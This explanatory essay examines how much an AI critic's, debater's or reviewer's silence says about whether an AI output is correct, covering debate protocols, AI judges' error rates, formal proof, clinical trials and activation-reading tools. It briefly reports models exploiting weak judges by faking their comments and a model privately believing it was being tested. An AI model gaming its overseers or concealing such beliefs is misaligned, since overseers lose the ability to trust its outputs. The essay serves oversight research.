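AI critics and debate can make a lack of objections more informative, up to a point. If an AI model rewarded for finding flaws in an output raises no objection that convinces the judge, the output is more likely to be sound than if one person had read it and found nothing. This assumes that the model is good at finding flaws and that the judge can check its objections. In recent experiments, debates between AI models made human judges somewhat more accurate, but results with AI judges were mixed.

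### What a critic's silence depends on

A critic exposes a flaw only if it finds the flaw, reports it and convinces the judge that it is real. The overall detection rate is the product of those three probabilities. If the critic finds 90% of flaws, reports 90% of the ones it finds and convinces the judge of 80% of the ones it reports, the detection rate is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 ≈ 0.65. With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the lack of a convincing objection then raises confidence that the output is correct from 80% to 91%, compared with 88% for a lone reviewer who catches half of all flaws.

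If the judge can follow only half of the reported objections, the detection rate drops to 0.41 and confidence rises only to 86%. That is less than the lone reviewer achieves, although the critic finds almost twice as many flaws.

The critic also needs an incentive to report the flaws it finds. If it gets the same reward whether or not it objects, it may let flaws pass. Rewarding every objection will teach it to invent objections, some of which will convince the judge. If the false-alarm rate in the example with a detection rate of 0.65 were 50% instead of 10%, a lack of objections would raise confidence only to 85%. Developers can instead reward the critic only when the judge upholds an objection, but then the critic can also be rewarded for objections that are persuasive and wrong.

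### Critiques written by AI

In early work on AI critics at OpenAI, language models wrote critiques of summaries (Saunders et al., 2022) and of AI-written code (McAleese et al., 2024). According to the overview in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, the critiques helped people find flaws, but the critics sometimes invented problems. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own outputs were harder to criticise, so it isn't obvious that critics will keep up as models improve.

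Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model can tell that an answer is flawed with how well it can explain the flaw. Their results suggested that even large models have relevant knowledge that doesn't show up in their critiques. Suppose a model correctly rates 80 of 100 flawed answers as flawed, but writes a valid critique of only 50 of those 80. Someone who accepts every answer that has no valid critique would accept 30 that the model would have rated as flawed. Asking for the rating as well would help, but the person would have to trust a rating they can't check.

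*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested critics on programming problems and logic puzzles with known answers. One copy of a model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a second copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the judge also made decisions after seeing only the proposer's side. The researchers scored the judges from 0 to 100, giving equal weight to performance on correct and incorrect solutions.

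| Task | Debating model | Judge | Change with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes were not statistically significant. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points with simpler instructions.

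In the three pairs where the critic helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected about the same share of right ones. Suppose a judge approves 90% of right solutions and 50% of wrong ones. Cutting the second figure to 41% would be a modest improvement, since the judge's approval would then raise 80% confidence in a solution to 90% instead of 88%.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge tested its objections instead of summarising them. In the two critic-judge pairs where it didn't help, the critic was about as good as the judge. Those judges also became much less likely to check the solution themselves when they had a critic, so a lack of objections from such a pair may be weaker evidence of correctness than it seems. According to the paper, five pairs are too few to establish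 a general rule.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later replies made no measurable difference to the judges, so a single independent critique may be enough on problems like these.

### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed a more structured contest in which two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards the winning model, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Each can also keep narrowing the dispute until the judge can settle it.

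Suppose an AI, the claimant, says that 1,024 receipts add up to £51,200, and another AI, the challenger, says that this is wrong. The judge has time to look at only one receipt. The debate could go like this:

1. The claimant divides the receipts into two halves and states a subtotal for each. The judge checks that the subtotals add up to £51,200.
2. The challenger picks the half whose subtotal it disputes.
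3. The claimant divides that half in two, and they continue until one receipt is left. This takes ten rounds.
4. The judge compares the receipt with the amount the claimant gave for it. If the amounts differ, the challenger wins. If they match, the claimant wins.

If the total is wrong, at least one of the two subtotals must be wrong, because two correct subtotals would give the correct total. An honest challenger can therefore follow the error down to a single receipt. If the total is right, an honest claimant can state correct subtotals every time, and the challenger will end up at a correct receipt. The judge settles a dispute about 1,024 receipts by checking ten additions and one receipt.

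This also makes a lack of objections informative. If a challenger could easily add up the receipts and would earn a reward for exposing a wrong total, but doesn't dispute the total, it has probably checked the total and found it right.

The judge still has to get the last check right. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a related set-up in which one AI answers a person's questions. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person does the check incorrectly. If these rates are 20% and 10%, a false claim survives one check at most 30% of the time and five independent checks at most about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵ = 0.0024). But if the person makes the same kind of mistake every time, extra checks help much less.

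### When nobody can find the flaw

The receipts are an easy case because the challenger can work out any subtotal. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a harder case, now called the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater gives an argument so long that neither side can find its flaw.

Suppose the claimant supports a false conclusion with an argument of 1,024 steps. One step is wrong, and neither side knows which. The challenger knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but in each round it has to guess which half of the remaining steps contains the error. Its chance of reaching the wrong step after ten rounds is one in 1,024. If it guesses wrong in any round, the judge ends up looking at a correct step and rules for the claimant.

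If the challenger says only that there must be a mistake somewhere, the judge can't tell whether the complaint is valid, because a dishonest challenger could say the same about a correct argument of the same length. So a skilled critic with every incentive to object may be unable to show the judge a specific error, even when it has good grounds for thinking the conclusion is false.

The claimant doesn't need to plan this, because training will make long arguments with hidden mistakes more common if they win debates.

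Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with a protocol called prover–estimator debate, in which the model that doubts the argument no longer has to locate the flaw:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims that together support it.
2. The estimator states a probability that each smaller claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of these claims and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.
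4. They repeat the process on that claim until it is simple enough for the judge to assess.

If a 1,000-step argument has one wrong step somewhere, an honest estimator can give each step a 99.9% probability of being correct. These estimates allow for a mistake without identifying the wrong step. The prover can't identify it either, so it can't show that any particular estimate is wrong.

But a dishonest estimator could give the same answer when all 1,000 steps are correct. If the steps are treated as independent, the chance that all of them hold is only 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To defend its argument, the prover would have to show that a step's probability of being correct is 100% instead of 99.9%, and the judge can't reliably detect such a small difference.

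The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion changes little when the estimates change slightly. A 1,000-step proof that fails if any step fails is unstable. A claim that at least 60% of 1,000 patients improved, when about 75% did, is stable because changing each patient's probability of improvement by 0.1 percentage points changes the expected share by only 0.1 points.

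Stability is a demanding requirement because some correct arguments are long chains in which every step matters. The protocol doesn't help a judge accept such arguments unless the prover can find a more stable one for the same conclusion.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems, with a stronger guarantee that honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. The guarantee is a mathematical result about ideal debaters, so it doesn't show that training would produce honest ones. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* points out that a safety argument based on debate would also need assumptions about how training converges and which strategies the models try along the way.

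### Debate with human judges

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. In many experiments, the consultant has to defend a wrong answer half the time.

Many early tests used questions about a long text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges were more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that many of the judges' errors in the human consultancies happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that more capable consultants made judges less accurate, but debaters optimised to be persuasive made them more accurate.

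The hidden text makes these results less relevant to AI oversight. A debater could help just by quoting a passage the judge had never seen. Someone reviewing an AI-written proof can usually read all of it but needs help checking it. Debate's advantage shrank in experiments where the judge could see the text.

Two more recent experiments tested people without a hidden text. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about the disease. Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9%, while consultancy lowered it by 1.3%. After the debates, they were right 70.1% of the time. If they were equally accurate on true and false claims, a verdict of "true" would have a likelihood ratio of 0.701/0.299 = 2.3 and raise 80% confidence in a claim to 90%.

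*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covers debates on ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life" (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words.

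Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate, a statistically significant gain, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. Participants who were very confident after a debate were right more often, and participants who had been unsure beforehand benefited most.

This is evidence that debate can correct mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is a low score when guessing gives 50%. The percentages match 38 and then 53 correct answers out of 92. With 92 judges, the 95% interval for their final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. The debate group also started about ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve. The groups' final scores differ by about nine points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

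If we take the 57.6% at face value and assume it applies equally to true and false statements, a judge's verdict that a statement is true raises 80% confidence to only 84%. A weighted vote of several judges' answers worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. A verdict with that accuracy would raise 80% confidence to 88%.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether people learned something more general from a debate by asking some participants afterward about a different point within the same subject. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the change was not significant.

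These experiments don't directly measure how informative a critic's silence is, because one debater always had to defend the false statement. In practice, overseers would often want to know what it means when a critic could have objected but didn't. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* comes closer to testing this because its critics were free to agree, but its judges were AI models.

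### Debate with AI judges

Developers would probably need AI judges to train models through debate at scale, but the evidence for them is weaker.

Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) had a weak AI judge stronger ones on mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, and found that debate did only slightly better than consultancy. When the debaters had no information hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat asking the judge the question directly.

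Carro and colleagues found similarly mixed results. Reading a debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Having AI judges discuss or vote in groups did not significantly improve accuracy, even with more judges.

Discussion could even favour mistakes. In groups of similar judges, outnumbered judges were more likely to abandon a right answer than to correct a wrong one, even when the judges with the right answer were more confident. The pattern reversed in more varied groups, which is some reason to choose judges that differ from one another.

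*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports a more favourable result for AI judges. With debate, models given a human profile, including views on COVID-19, reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But final accuracy alone doesn't show how much the debate contributed. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 was already right about 85% of the time before it read anything.

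Debate also uses more computing power than generating a single answer, and using that power another way might help as much. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which debate between models improved reasoning no more than a majority vote among the same number of answers. But those models were working together to reach an answer and had no weaker judge to convince.

The best argument for debate with AI judges may be its use in training. A model trained on the approval of a weaker judge can learn to exploit that judge, as Kenton and colleagues' model did by faking comments from it. Kenton and colleagues found that training through debate reduced this behaviour. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of such an effect. They also cite another 2026 experiment in which debate training raised accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters still learned to exploit the judge.

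The gap in ability between the judge and the debaters also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025) compared four oversight games and found that, for a given gap, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate. In all four games, the overseer succeeded less often against stronger systems.

### How well AI judges catch errors now

If an AI critic misses most errors, its lack of objections is weak evidence that an output is correct. In recent measurements, critics caught anywhere from almost none of the errors to nearly all of them, depending on the kind of error and how the researchers prompted the critics.

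Gull, Safder and colleagues (2026), in *ENGTRACE*, had AI models solve engineering problems and asked human experts to mark every incorrect step. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged some of these steps. Each judge accepted 90% to 97% of the incorrect steps it saw. Even if a judge accepted every correct step, its acceptance would raise confidence that a step is correct from 80% to at most 82%.

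That range excludes one weaker model's solutions, and the judges saw only steps that an automatic comparison had failed to match to the reference solution. Many of the errors were probably minor, since 175 of the 178 incorrect steps in solutions with a correct final answer were calculation errors. A judge asked about the reasoning might overlook a wrongly rounded number.

AI judges also missed more serious errors. The team took 60 sound solutions and misstated a rule or formula in each without changing the numbers. Four AI judges flagged at most about a third of these misstatements, though they raised no false alarms on the original steps. At those rates, someone who was 80% confident that a step was correct would become about 86% confident after an AI judge accepted it.

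Human experts did much better on a related task. Fifteen of them reviewed the computer templates that generate the problems, and each rejected all four planted defects in their own field. They had the advantage of having to solve one example from each template by hand before seeing its solution. But AI review can also miss flaws in the real templates. Three AI judges had passed 147 of the 150 after some revisions, and a majority of the experts then rejected 15 of those.

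The results were better when researchers gave the AI a narrow question. *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGUS, a system for checking studies that estimate a policy's effect by comparing places with and without it. Such studies rely on assumptions, for instance that both groups would have followed the same trend without the policy. ARGUS considers 11 requirements one at a time, looks for the relevant passages and asks a language model whether the evidence is adequate.

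The team planted 33 flaws in a short, made-up study. For 22 of them, they rewrote a passage to describe a poor choice of method, and for the other 11 they deleted the evidence for an assumption. ARGUS, using the 2024 model GPT-4o, caught 86% to 91% of the flawed passages over three runs, but only 45% of the deletions. A missing check seems harder to notice than a bad one, as it was for the peer reviewers who overlooked most reporting deficiencies in medical trials.

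However, ARGUS marked the six deletions it missed as "unknown" rather than "adequate", because it had found no relevant passage. An overseer who treats every output without a warning as approved would have let all six through, but one who distinguishes the two labels would have known to look further. A lack of objections is more informative if the critic has to report what it checked.

The drawback is that ARGUS often fails to reach a verdict: about 40% of its assessments of 26 real economics papers were "unknown". Two human annotators also assessed the evidence in five of the papers. Of the 33 assessments ARGUS completed for those five, 25 rated the risk higher than the annotators did, and none rated it lower.

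Claude Opus 4.8, a newer model, caught all 22 flawed passages in the made-up study, but it also flagged the corresponding part of the sound version in 18 of the 22 comparisons. With so many false alarms, an overseer would learn very little from its objections. A lack of objections might be strong evidence, since the model missed no flaws, but 22 cases are too few to establish that. If we treat the cases as independent, its true miss rate could be as high as 13%. At that rate, a lack of objections would raise an overseer's confidence that a passage is sound from 80% to only about 85%.

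AI judges also miss errors that need no expertise to verify. In *From Prose to Properties*, He, Liu and Chen (2026) planted 553 faults in tables of research results and asked AI judges whether the tables still supported the papers' claims. One judge caught 342 (62%) and another, which had a calculator, caught 319 (58%). A program that compared each claim with its table caught all 553.

### Judging research proposals

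Some of the work people most want AI critics to check has no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from weaker ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and scored them again. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers had clear and confident preferences.

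The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' preference on 60% of the pairs, which is barely above chance. The team estimates that another researcher would agree on 77%. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so the test can't rank the models reliably.

Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions, agreeing with the researchers on 69% of them. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues suspect that when both proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how closely each one answers it.

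Models that do well on other tasks can still score poorly. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, but they performed near chance here.

*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong. Estimated agreement among the researchers was only 53% before their discussions. It was 68% for preferences they held strongly after discussion, and the team then kept only pairs with a large difference in scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objects that both the researchers and Fable 5 had too little time. The commenter estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and notes that Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise the scores of both, so the result is better evidence about quick judgements than about what a thorough AI review could achieve.

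Models do much better when they can test their ideas. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models and human experts eight AI research problems and measured how efficiently they used experiments to make progress. The best human attempts needed 2.3 times as much computing for their experiments as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). A model could run an experiment, see that an idea had failed and try another. A critic gets no such feedback when judging a proposal or an argument about the risks of an AI that nobody has built yet.

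## What is stronger evidence that an AI output is correct?

Stronger evidence comes from checks whose result doesn't depend on anyone noticing a flaw. Developers can test an output on its real task, researchers can follow what happens to the people it affects, and a computer can verify a formal proof. Each works only for some kinds of output. People may have to decide whether to follow long-range research advice, or accept an argument that an AI system is safe, before any of these checks is available.

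### Testing on the real task

For synthetic scans, the best practical test is to train a model on them and then test it on scans of real patients from hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Testing it on more synthetic scans can greatly overstate its accuracy. Peng and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on generated X-rays, and it reached an AUROC of 0.994 on 50 other X-rays from the same generator, but 0.877 and 0.792 on two collections of real ones.

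Testing on one outside collection may not be enough either. The team also trained a model to recognise retinal detachment using synthetic photographs of the retina. It scored 0.963 on one set of real photographs and 0.663 on another. The score of a specialist eye model trained on real photographs fell slightly more, from 0.937 to 0.628, so synthetic training probably wasn't the main cause of the drop.

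A task test is also limited by its cases and labels. In the larger X-ray collection, Peng and colleagues counted every lung opacity as pneumonia, although some have other causes, and left out X-rays that were abnormal in other ways. A clinic can't leave those patients out, so the classifier may score lower than 0.877 there.

AUROC ignores whether the predicted risks are accurate, a property called calibration. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the disease. Suppose two models each sort 1,000 patients into the same two groups but give them different risks:

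| Group | Patients | Have pneumonia | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk | 200 | 80 (40%) | 40% | 60% |
| Lower risk | 800 | 20 (2.5%) | 2.5% | 15% |

Both models have an AUROC of 0.83 because they rank patients in the same order. But model A is well calibrated, while model B overestimates everyone's risk.

Decision curve analysis measures how much this matters. Suppose doctors treat anyone whose risk is at least 10%. By choosing that threshold, they accept up to nine unnecessary treatments for each patient who needs one, so an unnecessary treatment counts as a ninth of a necessary one. For a threshold t,

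net benefit = (patients treated correctly − patients treated unnecessarily × t/(1 − t)) / all patients.

With model A, doctors treat the 200 higher-risk patients, and the net benefit per 1,000 patients is 80 − 120/9 = 67. With model B, they treat everyone, and the net benefit is 100 − 900/9 = 0, the same as treating no one. If the threshold were 20%, doctors would treat the same 200 patients with either model, and the net benefit would be 50. A decision curve shows a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds, alongside the net benefit of treating everyone and of treating no one.

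Peng and colleagues' models for finding kidney stones on CT show why the extra analysis is useful. The model trained on synthetic scans had a slightly lower AUROC than the one trained on real scans (0.711 against 0.749), but its net benefit was generally higher. Neither model consistently did better than both treating everybody and treating nobody, which the AUROCs alone don't show.

The main drawback of these tests is that they need real, labelled scans, and developers make synthetic scans because real ones are in short supply. A hospital can sometimes solve this problem by running the test itself and sharing only the scores. Folguera-Profitós and Piera-Jiménez call for rigorous testing on outside data before anyone uses synthetic images to build clinical AI. For other AI outputs, the equivalent might be running a program on real inputs or repeating an experiment. A task test isn't possible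 if the task happens only once or a failure would be too dangerous.

### Following outcomes

The labels in a task test often come from experts, so they can contain the experts' mistakes. Patients' later outcomes can expose some of these mistakes. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that used this approach with about 106,000 women. The women were randomly assigned to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists without AI, or by one or two radiologists with an AI system that helped look for cancer and determined how many radiologists should read each mammogram.

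The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of the last one. A tumour that a radiologist overlooked can therefore count even if the radiologist never realises the mistake.

Screening with AI detected 80.5% of the known cancers, and screening without it detected 73.8%. Both groups had a false-alarm rate of 1.5%. A clear result therefore had a likelihood ratio in favor of no cancer of 0.985/0.195 = 5.1 with AI and 3.8 without. About 0.8% of the women in the AI group had a known cancer, and a clear result lowered that risk to about 0.16%. Here "no flaw found" is fairly strong evidence, and we know this because the trial measured how often screening missed cancers.

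The improvement in sensitivity needs some care, though. From the group sizes in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*, we can work out roughly how many cancers there were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers detected at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | about 82 | about 93 |

Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but there were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Because the women were randomly assigned, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers at the start. So most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have been diagnosed within two years without AI. Some would have appeared later, and treating them early may benefit those women, but others might never have caused harm.

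The difference in interval cancers could also be due to chance. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Gommers and colleagues had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they could. The trial therefore shows that AI-supported screening is unlikely to miss many more of these cancers, but not that it misses fewer.

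The number of interval cancers is an imperfect measure of how many cancers readers missed. Some interval cancers grow only after the screening, and a slow-growing tumour that a radiologist overlooked may take more than two years to cause symptoms.

Evidence of this kind is slow and expensive to collect. The trial began enrolling women in April 2021, these results came out in January 2026, and it took over 100,000 participants to observe about 175 interval cancers. A developer might replace an AI system several times in that period, and the results for one version may not apply to the next. Some questions, such as whether an AI system would cause a catastrophe, need an answer before the outcome occurs.

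### Formal proof

Mathematics offers a check that is both conclusive and quick. To use the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI system states the theorem in Lean's formal language and then supplies a proof. For the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even, the proof might go like this:

1. By definition, a number is even if it equals some whole number added to itself. So the two numbers are j + j and k + k.
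2. Their sum is (j + j) + (k + k).
3. The order and grouping of an addition don't change the result, so this equals (j + k) + (j + k).
4. That is j + k added to itself, so the sum is even.

Lean's core, the kernel, uses a fixed set of logical rules to check that each step follows from the definitions, earlier steps and theorems it has already checked. If step 3 ended in (j + k) + (j + j), the kernel would reject it. It checks every step this way even in a proof with a million steps, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. As with a completed sudoku, finding no error shows that the proof is correct.

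In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced that its AI system had proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which had been open since 2008. The conjecture concerns how often a computer has to read its input to answer a yes-or-no question about a random string of 0s and 1s. The theorem implies that on most such strings, a quantum computer can't answer the question with exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), the system found a proof on the third day of a run, and the proof checker Lean accepted it. The system then improved the result twice, and Lean accepted the final version too.

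An earlier attempt to prove the same conjecture shows what Lean adds. In 2019, the mathematicians Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof, and Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, wrote about it on his blog. Aaronson reports in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)* that Keller and Klein later withdrew the proof because another mathematician had found what looked like a fatal flaw in one step. Lean's kernel would have rejected a proof with such a gap. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) accepted the new proof before he understood it himself, because Lean had certified it and other experts had gone through it and understood it.

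It remains to check whether the formal statement matches what the mathematicians meant. The conjecture is that some input bit to a polynomial must have at least a certain influence on the polynomial's value, however many bits there are. Suppose the formal statement differed only in allowing a separate minimum for each number of bits, so that the minimum could shrink as the number of bits grew. Lean would accept a proof of that too, but mathematicians have known that easy result for decades, and it wouldn't settle the question about quantum computers.

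Swayne (2026) reports in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* that the PSI team's paper also states its version of the original conjecture in Lean. Readers can then compare the formal wording with what Aaronson and Ambainis proposed. They need to read only the statement and its definitions, which are usually much shorter than the proof. The Lean project's public benchmark divides the work in the same way, with careful review for new problems and automatic verification for solutions.

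Lean also can't check what people conclude from a theorem. After the announcement, the computer scientist Pedro Domingos told his followers that the dream of quantum supremacy was dead. Aaronson replied that the theorem rules out only one kind of quantum advantage, which he had already expected not to exist, and doesn't affect the quantum method for factoring large numbers.

Formal proof requires translating a claim and its proof into Lean, though AI systems now do much of this work. The larger limitation is that few claims outside mathematics and computing are precise enough to translate. Lean can verify that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification covers everything users need or that a synthetic scan resembles a real patient's.

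### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an output. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool from Anthropic that translates activations into text. One AI model writes a description of the activations, a second tries to reconstruct them from the description alone, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. The descriptions indicated that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the team supported this finding with other methods.

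But a description can lead to the right reconstruction and still be false. This is the main objection in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026). For example, if only one person in a room is wearing a hat, "the man in the red hat" identifies him even if his hat is orange. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found that as training went on, the descriptions became more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contained more unsupported details.

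In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said it had become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect a model's activations (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The team is concerned that people who read only a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

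Even a perfectly reliable tool would give only indirect evidence that an output is correct. It might reveal that a model had concealed something, but a model can also be wrong without concealing anything. Outside reviewers usually can't use such tools on the leading commercial models, because the companies don't release the models' internal data.

### When none of these is available in time

Suppose an AI system recommends a ten-year research programme, or argues that a new model is safe to release. There is no answer key, the outcome won't be known for years, and the important claims are too vague to formalise in Lean. Someone still has to decide, and the main evidence may be that reviewers read the argument and found nothing wrong.

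Reviewers can make that evidence easier to interpret by reporting how often they catch errors. They might write: "We spent six hours on this argument and found no flaw. On similar arguments, we caught 14 of 40 planted errors and objected to 3 of 40 sound passages." The likelihood ratio is (37/40)/(26/40) = 1.4, which raises 80% confidence to 85%. Because 40 planted errors give only a rough estimate of the detection rate, any figure from 82% to 88% would be reasonable.

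Reporting the detection rate for each kind of error would be even more useful. Suppose the reviewers caught 11 of 16 wrong calculations but only 3 of 24 unjustified assumptions. With the same false-alarm rate, a review that finds no errors should raise someone's confidence that the argument contains no wrong calculation from 80% to 92%, but their confidence that it contains no unjustified assumption only from 80% to 81%. In an argument about safety, unjustified assumptions may well matter more than wrong calculations.

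These rates are difficult to measure for the hardest arguments, because the organisers need sound arguments to plant the errors in. They could use older arguments whose conclusions have since proved right, but reviewers may spot mistakes more easily in familiar material. A rate measured this way is still better than none, as long as the organisers report what kind of material they used.

Reviewers who work in different ways are less likely to miss the same flaw. One could follow the reasoning, another could recalculate the results from the raw data without seeing the conclusion, and a third could assume that the conclusion is false and look for the most likely reason. AI models could also debate each other.

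Checking whether the parts of an output agree with one another also helps, and it doesn't require knowing the right answer. Peng and colleagues generated ultrasound images that showed both a neck artery and the speed of the blood flowing through it. A narrowing in an artery should change the flow predictably. Each part of the images looked recognisable, but an expert found that the anatomy, the flow and the measured speeds didn't always match. A reviewer of a research plan could similarly check whether the budget and the timetable are based on the same number of staff.

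Another approach is to split an argument into parts and test those that can be tested. He and his colleagues built a program that does this for claims in research papers. For each claim, someone specifies which numbers to compare, which cases the claim covers and what would count as a failure. The program reports that the claim holds, that the evidence contradicts it, or that the evidence is inconclusive. One claim in their collection was that a new measure predicts accuracy better than the usual one on four named datasets. The new measure does better on all four but not on a fifth, which the claim excludes, so a test that included the fifth would wrongly reject the claim.

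Of 243 claims in 33 structured research records, the team could turn only 54 (22%) into tests with evidence attached. The program could evaluate 40 of these, of which 32 passed and eight failed. Two failures exposed published papers in which a sentence contradicted the paper's own table, and the papers' authors confirmed both errors. Four others came from mistakes in the records, not in the research. He and colleagues had designed the tests around these same claims, so the share they could test in new papers might be lower. A claim that passes may still be wrong, since most of the tests check only that the text agrees with the reported numbers.

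Splitting an argument also shows how much depends on the parts that nobody can test. Suppose a developer argues that a model is safe to release for three reasons:

- It refused all 2,000 dangerous requests in a test.
- Those requests resemble the ones that real attackers would make.
- It behaves the same way when it isn't being tested.

If we are 99%, 80% and 60% sure of these claims and treat them as independent, we should be 47.5% sure that all three are true. Checking the test records until we are certain of the first claim would raise it only to 48%. Evidence that raised our confidence in the third claim from 60% to 90% would raise it to 71%. Reviewers would do better to spend most of their time on the third claim, even though the test records are the easiest to check.

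Some long-range advice also implies predictions that people can check early. If an AI recommends a ten-year programme because it expects a method to keep working on larger models, it can predict the result of the next experiment. If that prediction is wrong, people would have a reason to reconsider the programme after a few months instead of ten years. A correct prediction would support the advice, but only modestly if most experts would have predicted the same result.
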